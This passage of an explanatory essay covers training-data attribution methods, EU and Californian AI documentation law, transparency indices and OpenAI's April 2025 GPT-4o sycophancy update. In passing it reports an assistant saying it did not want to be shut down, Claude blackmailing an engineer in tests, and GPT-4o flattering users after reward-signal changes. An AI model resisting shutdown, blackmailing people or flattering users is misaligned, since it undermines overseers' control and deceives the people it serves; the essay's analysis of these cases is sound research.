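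The calculation is much harder for large networks because the Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For the largest K2-Horizon model, it would have more than 10²³ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and represents its part of the Hessian with much smaller matrices. This allowed influence functions to be applied to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application was to a model with 300 million.

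The researchers asked, among other things, why an AI assistant had said it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training passages shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage came from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal asks its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. The larger model appeared to have generalised from the theme of survival. Influence was also spread over many passages, which suggests that the model had not memorised its answers from a few.

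A stranger finding was that a training passage had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. When the researchers reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero. Someone reading the corpus therefore can't assume that the model learned a fact from every sentence that states it.

The study covered only pretrained models, although the shutdown answer came from a fine-tuned assistant. It left out the attention layers and searched only part of the training corpus. It also did not check its estimates by retraining the large models, which would have been too expensive.

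### The fragility dispute

Three years earlier, Basu, Pope and Feizi had made that check on small networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They removed training examples one at a time, continued training, and measured how well the estimates ranked the real effects. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation. For pictures of handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.22 in a ResNet-50. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15. Hyperparameters also affected the correlation. In a tiny network that classified flowers, it was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without.

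The derivation assumes that there is a single best set of weights and that training has reached it, which helps to explain these failures. Large networks have many good sets of weights, and developers usually stop training before it converges on any of them.

The retraining that served as ground truth was also unreliable. Basu and colleagues tested the ImageNet network by training it for two more passes through the data without the chosen photograph. When they instead kept every photograph, the loss on one test image still changed by 0.68, which could easily mask the effect of removing one picture in 1.2 million. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) also re-examined the validation procedures.

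A fuller reply came from Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*. They divided the mismatch into five parts and found that three did most of the damage. The estimate starts from the trained weights and not from random ones, it includes a term that discourages the weights from moving, and it ignores the effect of training for longer. They then wrote down a different problem, which the usual formula solves quite accurately:

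minimise (1/N) Σ D(new prediction, old prediction) + ε L(z, w) + (λ/2) ‖w − wₛ‖²

Here wₛ stands for the weights at the end of training, D measures how far the network's prediction on each training example has moved, and λ sets the penalty for moving the weights. For squared error, D is half the squared difference between the old and new predictions. A negative ε makes the network do worse on the example while changing as little else as possible.

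Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question, and that these answers are still useful for finding mislabelled examples. Both points seem right, but the method still doesn't explain how training produced a behaviour. Whether a model would have pleaded for its life without the Hal story depends on what a training run without the story would have produced. Influence functions instead approximate the finished model after a small adjustment. Grosse and colleagues, who checked their estimates against this adjusted model, acknowledge that they did not examine how well it captures training itself.

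### Differentiating the whole training run

A more accurate approach follows each example's effect through every step of training. Suppose the loss curves with sharpness s, as in the overshooting calculation, and an example shifts a weight by one unit. Each later step multiplies what remains of that shift by 1 − ηs. If ηs is 0.1, about 35 per cent is left after ten steps, so examples seen late affect the final weights more than those seen early, which the ordinary influence function does not account for.

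*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does this calculation for a real network by working backwards from the last training step to the first. At each step, it reloads the network's weights and the batch of examples, then computes how slightly changing the weight given to each example would have affected the final result. This requires the seed, the data order and enough saved states to reconstruct the run, so a published summary of the training would not be enough.

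The MAGIC paper checked its estimates by retraining on many versions of the dataset, each with a different random 1 per cent removed, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. The rank correlation between the two is called the linear datamodeling score. For a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods, including EK-FAC, did no better than guessing.

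MAGIC's main drawback is that explaining each output takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. The first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model took about 6 million GPU-hours to train, so tracing a single answer could take 18 to 30 million. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed for explaining many outputs by combining several in each backward pass and then estimating the influences on each. The table gives the paper's scores for 500 outputs, checked against 300 models retrained with 1 per cent of the data removed.

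| Backward passes | Image classifier (10 million parameters) | Language model (92 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

The method keeps about half of the accuracy with a fifth of the passes. Each pass still takes several times as much compute as a training run, so attribution is practical only for small models and short fine-tuning runs. The language-model experiments in both studies covered fine-tuning but not pretraining, where most of a model's knowledge comes from.

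A high score shows only that MAGIC can predict what one particular run, with its seed and data order fixed, would have produced from slightly different data. Another seed might give a different answer. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies how the whole range of results across seeds depends on the data. It also shows that influence functions can be derived from this approach without assuming a single best set of weights, which gives the old formula a better foundation than it had in 2020. MAGIC's accuracy also falls as more data is removed, noticeably by 20 per cent. Testing an explanation such as "the model learned this from science fiction" means predicting the effect of removing a large, related body of text, which may be harder than predicting the effect of removing a random 1 per cent.

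### Cheaper checks for large models

When retraining takes too much compute, researchers use other tests. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes retrieval benchmarks, which measure whether a method ranks known supporting examples first. For instance, a document that states a fact should rank highly when the model recalls that fact. The ranking is easy to check, but the order-reversal result shows that a passage can state a fact and still have almost no estimated influence.

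A high influence score can also mislead. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates influence functions on language-model pretraining, warns that an example may score highly because it shares a different feature with the output, one that often occurs alongside the feature of interest. A passage about Hal might score highly for its theme of survival, or only because it is a conversation between a person and a machine. The score alone doesn't show which feature is responsible.

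A quick causal test is to train the finished model a little further on the top-ranked examples and see whether the output becomes more likely. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses this test, then checks it by removing the top 20, 50 or 100 examples and retraining from scratch. The retraining check covered only four outputs, from small models. For larger models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting data.

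For now, attribution is best used to suggest causes that retraining can then test. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution's distinctive use is explanation, and that the examples that most influenced a model are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

### Watching a mechanism form

Grosse and colleagues expected influence functions to completely miss large rearrangements of the network during training. The best-studied example is grokking, a sudden late improvement on new data. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022, and a year later Nanda and colleagues explained a case of it in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They worked out how the network did its calculations, then followed those calculations through the saved checkpoints.

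Their network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the rest. After thousands more passes through the data, its performance on the remaining pairs rose sharply until it was nearly perfect.

The finished network had learned to do the sum by rotation, much as people add hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees more, so the answer is 2. The network represented each number a by the sine and cosine of an angle θa, where θ is a multiple of 2π/113. It combined two numbers with the identity

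cos(θ(a + b)) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb

and the matching one for sines. It then gave each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(θ(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder. One value of θ is hardly enough, because the best wrong answer scores 0.998 when the right one scores 1. The network used five, and a wrong answer that scores well for one of them usually scores badly for others.

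Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could measure it at every checkpoint. They calculated the loss with only the part of the output that used the five angles, then again with that part removed. The results divided the training run into three phases.

| Passes through the data | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training pairs |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method gradually formed, while performance on new pairs stayed poor |
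| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded and performance on new pairs rose sharply |

The sudden improvement therefore had a gradual cause. The rotation method had been growing for thousands of passes, but the memorised answers interfered with it on new pairs. Weight decay favoured the rotation method because it fits the data with smaller weights.

This account meets all three criteria unusually well. It attributes grokking to weight decay and the shortage of data. When the researchers trained without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network didn't grok, and with much more data the delay disappeared. The rotation method's early growth also predicts the later improvement before the test scores change. But the explanation may not apply to every case, because Kumar and colleagues later produced grokking in other small networks without weight decay.

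It also leaves out some details, such as which five angles the network uses, which depends on the seed. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that modest changes to the architecture or the starting weights could lead a network to a different method of modular addition. A developer who explained one network and assumed the next worked the same way might be wrong, even if both scored perfectly.

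### From toy networks to language models

Researchers have found similar events in language models, with weaker evidence about their causes. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" once, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". The researchers examined checkpoints of models with up to 13 billion parameters and found that these heads formed in a short period early in training, at the same time as the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text. Switching the heads off in small models reduced this ability, but the evidence for large models was mostly that the two changes happened at the same time.

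Public checkpoints have let researchers outside the companies do such work. Tigges and colleagues (2024) used the Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, to follow how the mechanisms behind several simple language tasks developed during training. The mechanisms appeared after similar amounts of data in models of different sizes. Individual attention heads sometimes stopped performing a function and others took over, but the overall method stayed the same. Although the tasks were far simpler than deciding whether to blackmail an engineer, this is encouraging for attempts to explain behaviour at a higher level than individual weights.

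*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) combines all three approaches on Pythia. It uses influence functions to find the training examples that contributed most to induction heads, then retrains with some of them removed or repeated. This changed how the heads developed, whereas removing or repeating random examples did not. Highly repetitive text, such as the code behind web pages and scientific documents, was especially important. These results trace a mechanism to a cause in the training data, but the mechanism is simple and the models are fairly small.

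Nobody has an account like this for a whole large model. The modular addition network had roughly 200,000 weights and one task, and researchers knew the right answer for every possible input. Even the mechanisms that large models have after training are mostly unknown. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its interpretability team publishes research, opens with the observation that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

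That team has lowered its immediate ambitions. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team is turning to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, describes a similar change for his team at Google DeepMind in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Lindsey also reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, so developers still can't reliably predict how training will generalise.

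Lindsey's team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on these tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The tools examine the model as it is now. A monitor might catch a model planning to blackmail someone, but the developer would still have to change the training and run it again to find out whether the plan came from science fiction, a gap in the safety training or something else.

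## What the rules ask for and what developers disclose

Neither European nor Californian law requires developers to run such experiments, but European law does require them to record how they trained a system or model and give reasons for its design. Most of these duties come from the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which lists the documents required for high-risk systems and, separately, those required for general-purpose AI models. High-risk systems have uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as sorting job applications, scoring credit or assisting in surgery. General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The company that puts the system or model on the market, which the Act calls the provider, must write the documents.

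### High-risk systems

The table sorts the eight clauses of point 2 on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, which lists the documents for high-risk systems.

| Clause | What the provider must describe | Kind of transparency |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | The methods and steps of development, including any pre-trained systems it used | Training documentation |
| 2(b) | The system's general logic, the key design choices and their rationale, what the system is designed to optimise for, and trade-offs | Mostly design justification |
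| 2(c) | The architecture and the computing power | Training documentation |
| 2(d) | The training methods and datasets, including their origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | Training documentation |
| 2(e) | Human oversight, including tools that help users interpret outputs | Explanation of outputs |
| 2(f) | Changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance | Documentation of later versions |
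| 2(g) | Validation and testing, with signed and dated reports | Evidence of performance |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity | None |

Clause 2(b) makes design justification a legal requirement. The provider must explain its key design choices, including its assumptions about the people whom the system will affect, and describe any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's other requirements. Point 4 of the annex also requires it to explain why its performance metrics are appropriate. These requirements cover much of what Selbst, Barocas and others wanted developers to disclose. The health program that used spending as a stand-in for illness was American, but a European provider of a similar high-risk system would have to write that assumption down, and an official who read it could ask whether it held for every group of patients.

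The annex's weak point is that it doesn't define "rationale". A provider doesn't have to name the alternatives it rejected, say how many settings it tried or give any evidence. "We used AdamW because most developers do" counts as a rationale, although convention is among the weakest reasons for a choice.

Clause 2(b) also requires the provider to state what the system "is designed to optimise for", which covers the objective but not what the model learned from it. For the pneumonia model, the truthful answer would have been the prediction of deaths, which would have revealed nothing about asthma. The provider must also describe "the relevance of the different parameters", which might require more, depending on what "parameters" means. For a credit-scoring formula with ten weights, it could mean saying how much each weight counts. Nobody can comply if the phrase refers to the weights of a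 large neural network, but if it refers to hyperparameters, an importance score would probably be enough.

None of the eight clauses requires an account of how training led to a behaviour. Point 3 requires the provider to describe foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk. A company that knew its skin classifier relied on rulers would have to report this, but it wouldn't have to find out why.

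The European Commission's *AI Act* page defends the law partly on the grounds that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. The Act addresses this problem through clause 2(e), which covers tools for interpreting outputs, and Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain high-risk decisions. Both provisions, however, concern the system once it is trained, rather than how training produced its behaviour.

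### General-purpose models

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* uses similar wording for general-purpose models. Providers must describe the architecture, training methods, data, computing power and energy used, along with the key design choices and the rationale for them. The annex leaves out the clauses on trade-offs and on the people affected, perhaps because the provider of a general-purpose model can't know all its uses. Providers of models with *systemic risk* (the most capable models) must also describe how they evaluated the models, tested them against attacks, and adapted them through alignment and fine-tuning.

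A provider can show that it complies by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up. The Code's *Model Documentation Form* turns the annex into fields with recommended lengths. These are the fields that bear most closely on training and design.

| Field | Recommended length | Who may see it | Kind of transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 20 words | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers | Training documentation |
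| Design of the model, with rationale and assumptions | 100 words | AI Office, national authorities | Both documentation and justification |
| Design of the training process | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities | Both documentation and justification |
| Decision rationale | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities | Design justification |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities | Training documentation |
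| How the provider cleaned and processed data | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers | Training documentation |
| Measures to detect biases in the data | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities | Training documentation |

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Downstream providers are companies that build the model into their own systems.

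In the "decision rationale" field, the provider describes "how and why key design choices were made in model training". Official forms rarely include this question. The recommended length is 200 words, which is only enough for two or three choices, since a proper report of the K2 team's batch-size test, with the alternative, the model sizes and the losses, would take about 80. Providers may write more.

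The form has a 400-word field on the training process, where providers should give their key design choices and assumptions. In the form's example of a good answer, an imaginary provider starts from random weights, uses the Adam optimiser, passes over the pretraining data once, and then trains on human preferences for ten passes. The provider states the purpose of the preference training but doesn't explain why it chose Adam or the number of passes in either stage. A real provider that followed this example would document its training well but justify almost none of its design choices.

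### Who receives the form

Providers must give downstream companies the fields of the form intended for them without waiting for a request. Authorities receive information only on request. According to the EU Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office must request particular items, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary for its work at that time. National authorities must request information through the AI Office. Everyone who receives information must protect trade secrets. The Code only encourages providers to consider publishing the form, although the Act separately requires a public summary of the training data.

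The form also gives some recipients more precise figures than others. The AI Office can learn the number of parameters and the training compute to two significant figures. National authorities can learn only a parameter range, such as 100 to 500 billion, and the compute to the nearest power of ten. Downstream companies get the parameter range but nothing about compute.

These rules leave a gap when a company builds a high-risk system on somebody else's model. Suppose a firm adapts a general-purpose model to help hospitals decide which patients to see first. Under Annex IV, the firm must explain its own system's general logic and key design choices, and how it used the pre-trained model. But it has no right to see the fields where the model's provider explains the model's design. The firm can request further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to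 comply with the Act, and the provider should normally answer within 14 days. It is unclear whether this covers the reasons for the model's design, and the provider can object that those reasons are trade secrets.

Free and open-source models are exempt from the form unless they pose systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model took fewer, so its developers probably don't need to fill in the form. They have published far more than it requires, but the exemption depends on the licence and on free access to the weights, architecture and usage information, so another developer could qualify without publishing its training code or any reason for the model's design.

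### Intended behaviour and actual behaviour

Providers of models with systemic risk who follow the Code's Safety and Security chapter must also send the AI Office a Model Report before release. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, the report covers the risks the provider identified, how it analysed and reduced them, the model's behaviour, and external evaluations.

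The report must describe how the provider intends the model to behave. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, divides this description into the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse to help with, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the provider gives it before each conversation). It argues that the description should be detailed enough for the AI Office to judge whether the provider's safety measures are appropriate. For example, a rule against helping people make bombs should specify whether the model may still give general information about them.

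A statement of intentions helps the Office recognise a failure. Anthropic presumably never intended Claude to blackmail an engineer, and a written specification would confirm that the behaviour was a fault. But the specification can't show what caused the fault, and a company could send the same one with a model that had the fault and with one that didn't. The evaluations in the report might distinguish the two models, but they measure behaviour without tracing its cause.

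The chapter also requires providers to justify their decisions, but mostly those about risk. They must give reasons for the level of risk they will accept and may go ahead only if the model's risk stays within that level. A company could justify a release thoroughly without saying why it chose the model's architecture or learning rate.

Two parts of the chapter come closer to explanation from training. The list of suitable evaluation methods includes research on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a fault so that researchers can study it. The experiments with insecure code were of this type and connected a behaviour to its training data, but a provider can choose other methods from the list. The chapter also requires a root cause analysis after a serious incident, covering the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them. The factors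 it mentions are the inputs and any failures of the safety measures. An investigator could add the training data, but a report that identified only a malicious prompt and a faulty filter would probably comply.

The law could require a provider that knows of a serious fault in its model to report which causes it has tested and what it found, including when it found nothing. The law couldn't sensibly require a full explanation of how training produced the model's behaviour.

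### Enforcement

The duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a company for refusing to supply information. These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

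The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026), Mätzler writes that the Office's approach had been very cooperative until then. He is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he saw this at first hand but also has clients' interests to protect. He says the requests show that the Office now expects providers to have checked whether the rules apply to them, prepared their documentation, and either signed the Code or complied in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The Office has also set up channels for complaints, whistleblowers and reports from downstream providers, without which it would depend heavily on what companies choose to write.

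Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Nobody yet has to produce the documents in Annex IV, so it is too early to say how detailed the rationales in them will be.

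### Other laws and an international standard

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. They must give the sources or owners of the datasets, say whether these contain personal information or copyrighted material, and describe how they cleaned the data. This is training documentation, although developers must also explain how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose and what they meant the cleaning to achieve. The law doesn't cover the architecture, the hyperparameters or the objective.

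SB 53, another Californian law in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model that gives its intended uses and restrictions. The largest companies must also publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. The law requires hardly any training documentation and no reasons for the model's design. Companies can remove trade secrets from what they publish but, usefully, must describe what they removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows.

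The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a different kind of openness in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. European data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court decided that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, how it had used her data to reach the result. It could do this by telling her how different data would have changed the outcome. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy her right.

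The judgment concerns how a finished system treats one person's data, so it doesn't require any of the three kinds of transparency discussed here. It does show that one kind of openness may not provide another. A credit agency could publish its full training record and explain every design choice, and still have to explain to this customer how its system treated their data.

ISO/IEC 12792, a 2025 international standard, provides a common vocabulary for describing AI systems, their models and their data. It is voluntary and doesn't set what a company must publish. It could help a regulator and a provider agree on what a field means, which would have been useful for the phrase "the relevance of the different parameters".

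| Rule | Training documentation | Design justification | Explanation from training | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Detailed | Yes, including assumptions about people | No | Authorities |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Detailed | Yes, usually brief | No | AI Office and national authorities, with part for downstream companies |
| AB 2013 | Data only | Purpose of data and cleaning | No | Public |
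| SB 53 | Very little | Risk management only | No | Public, apart from redactions |
| Dun & Bradstreet judgment | No | No | No | The person affected |

### What companies publish

The best measure of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led group has produced since 2023. "Foundation model" means nearly the same as "general-purpose AI model". The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator that a company's disclosures satisfy. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

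The fall from 58 exaggerates how much individual companies changed. Nine companies appear in both editions, and their published scores fell by only about six points on average. The other four, rated for the first time, averaged about 22 and pulled the mean down. Even the smaller fall is hard to interpret, because 55 of the indicators were new, 36 were modified, and only nine stayed the same. Wan and colleagues deliberately made some indicators stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for.

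There is also direct evidence that companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but then stopped naming a provider. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, and the company's score fell from 60 to 31. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent to 30 per cent.

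Companies were least open about how they made their models. On average they satisfied 9.2 of the 34 indicators on data, compute, methods and other resources. Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none. Within that group, three indicators cover training methods:

| Indicator | Companies that satisfied it |
|---|---|
| All the stages of development | Roughly half |
| The objective at each stage | Roughly half |
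| Code with which others can train and run the model | IBM only |

Stages and objectives are close to the minimum a training record can contain, and fewer companies disclosed them than in earlier editions. Of the three, only the code would let an engineer check details the company forgot to describe. Five of the 13 companies released their weights, but only one of those five also released this code. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell how much of a good score came from the model having already seen the questions.

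The Index has biases. It scores only companies, so OLMo and Apertus are absent, and it rated models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, that the companies have since replaced. It also favours companies that write their own reports. When a company didn't submit one, Wan and colleagues wrote it from public sources, and these reports scored about half as much as the companies' own. This is partly because companies can disclose new facts in their reports, and probably also because secretive companies are less likely to write one.

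### What the Index does not count

Companies cannot earn a point on any of the 100 indicators for explaining why they chose their architecture, optimiser or learning rate. One indicator covers the architecture, but it requires only a detailed description. A few others come closer to covering reasons, since companies earn points for stating the purpose of each data-processing method and of their synthetic data, and for matching each safety measure to the risk it should reduce.

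IBM disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, of which $2 million went on hyperparameter searches, as much as on the final pretraining run. IBM earned a point on the Index for this figure, but no point was available for reporting which settings the searches covered or what they found, which an outsider would need to know to judge the design. A company can therefore score 100 without publishing any evidence for its choice of architecture.

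Explanations of how training produced a model's behaviour are almost as rare. The closest indicator is whether a company has measured and published the effects of its post-training safety measures. Comparing a model with and without safety training shows what difference that training made, which is part of a causal explanation. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI satisfied the indicator, and no company published enough for others to reproduce the results.

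The AI Act goes further on design reasons than the Index, the leading measure of voluntary openness, does. But the Index is stricter about publication, since it gives no credit for anything a company tells only a regulator. Mistral, for example, committed itself to preparing the full form when it signed the Code of Practice, yet it scored zero on the Index's 34 indicators about how it made its model. This is possible because the form goes to the authorities and not to the public.

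Companies that signed at least part of the Code scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that didn't sign. Most of this difference came from information about how people use the models, such as usage policies. Without IBM, the gap falls to about four points. Wan and colleagues point out that the Code was too recent to have affected the scores. They expect the Act's public summary of training data to improve future scores.

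### The trade-secret objection

Companies usually defend withholding information by saying that competitors would benefit. Anthropic gave this reason for 27 of the 100 indicators, in a standard sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google argued more specifically that details of its data could help attackers poison that data, and that the exact amount of compute, combined with the number of parameters and a summary of the data, could reveal its methods.

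The arithmetic supports Google's second point. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the gradient:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Anyone who knows two of these can estimate the third, so a company that publishes its compute and its model's size also reveals roughly how large its dataset is. For the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, dividing 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations by 6 × 70 billion gives about 16 trillion tokens, and the true figure is 15 trillion.

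It isn't clear how much a competitor would gain from this. A competitor who knows that a model learned from 15 trillion tokens still doesn't know which tokens they were or how the company filtered them. IBM disclosed its compute and every other resource on the list, and it still sells its models. Wan and colleagues conclude that the wide differences between companies reflect priorities more than outside pressure. But IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers, sell mainly to businesses, which have reason to want this information. A company that competes mainly on having the most capable model may have more to lose from disclosing it.

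Some of the secrecy also has little to do with competitors. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Wanting to avoid a lawsuit is understandable, but it is a poor reason for the law to protect the information, because the people whose work the company used may need that information to enforce their rights. In other cases it is hard to identify any secret, since a rival would have learned very little if, for example, OpenAI had named its compute provider again in 2025.

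The objection is strongest against detailed design justification. A full record of IBM's hyperparameter searches would let a competitor skip much of that $2 million of work, and the failed settings would be as useful as the successful ones. The objection is weaker for value judgements. If the developer of a screening program treats one missed illness as equivalent to eight needless tests, publishing that ratio would reveal none of the engineering, and patients have an obvious interest in knowing it.

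Trade secrets matter least for explaining how training produced a model's behaviour, because developers usually have no finished explanation to hide. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published experiments on why their models misbehaved, although neither scored any points on the Index's indicators for compute or data properties.

### Disclosure to regulators only

The AI Act compromises by requiring companies to give the details to an authority that must keep them confidential. The AI Office can compare the forms of several companies, which no outsider can do, and can fine a provider that misleads it. A company may also be more candid about failed runs and doubtful choices in a confidential document than in one that customers and journalists will read.

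One reply is that the Office may never see the decision rationale. Providers keep the form for ten years, but the Office sees only the items it requests, and it may request only what is strictly necessary. Officials would often need to suspect a problem before asking for the rationale, but they might need to read it to suspect one. Supporters of the compromise could answer that a provider still has to write the form before the model goes on the market, and that having to write down a reason can expose the lack of one. This is plausible for careful companies, but a careless one could fill 200 words with conventions and disclose them only if asked.

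Another reply is that a small regulator with confidential access to a provider's documents is unlikely to have specialists in every technical question, and its staff can't show the documents to the person most likely to notice a mistake. Researchers outside the companies found that poorly tuned baselines had made new optimisers look better than they were, and that a comparison between SGD and Adam depended on one neglected constant. They could do so because the original claims and settings were public. Checking reasons takes more expertise than checking records. An official can check whether a provider's token count matches its logs, but must know the alternatives to judge whether the provider compared the right ones.

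People affected by a model also can't dispute an assumption they have never seen, even if they would know at once that it was wrong. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice limited this problem by ruling that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the secret against the person's right of access and decides how much to disclose.

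A similar division would suit the Model Documentation Form. Providers could publish their objectives, their value judgements and the alternatives they considered, while keeping the exact settings and experimental results for the AI Office. As under SB 53, they could mark what they had removed and say why. They could also publish a cryptographic hash of the complete form on the day of release, to guard against anyone rewriting the reasons after something went wrong. The form already has a field for a hash that identifies the model, so adding this one would take almost no extra work.

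## Cases in which the three come apart

A completed form, even one with a published hash, is useful only if its fields contain what people later need to know. We can test this on four episodes from 2025 and 2026 in which a model acquired a behaviour that did not obviously follow from its data or design. Nobody had to fill in the EU's Model Documentation Form for these models at the time, so its likely contents are an inference from the fields.

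### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that made it flatter its users. The model also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to decide to change the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

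OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, called it "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was delighted with the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which reminded him of a good report on a service outage.

According to the second post, OpenAI scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning with a weighted mix of reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

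Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has a share s of the total weight, the rewards are

honest: 0.8(1 − s) + 0.5s = 0.8 − 0.3s

flattering: 0.6(1 − s) + 0.9s = 0.6 + 0.3s

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once s, the share of the weight given to user feedback, is more than a third. A change that gives user feedback a fifth of the weight leaves the honest answer ahead, by 0.74 to 0.66, so a developer who tested two such changes separately would have approved both. Together they raise the share to two-fifths, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

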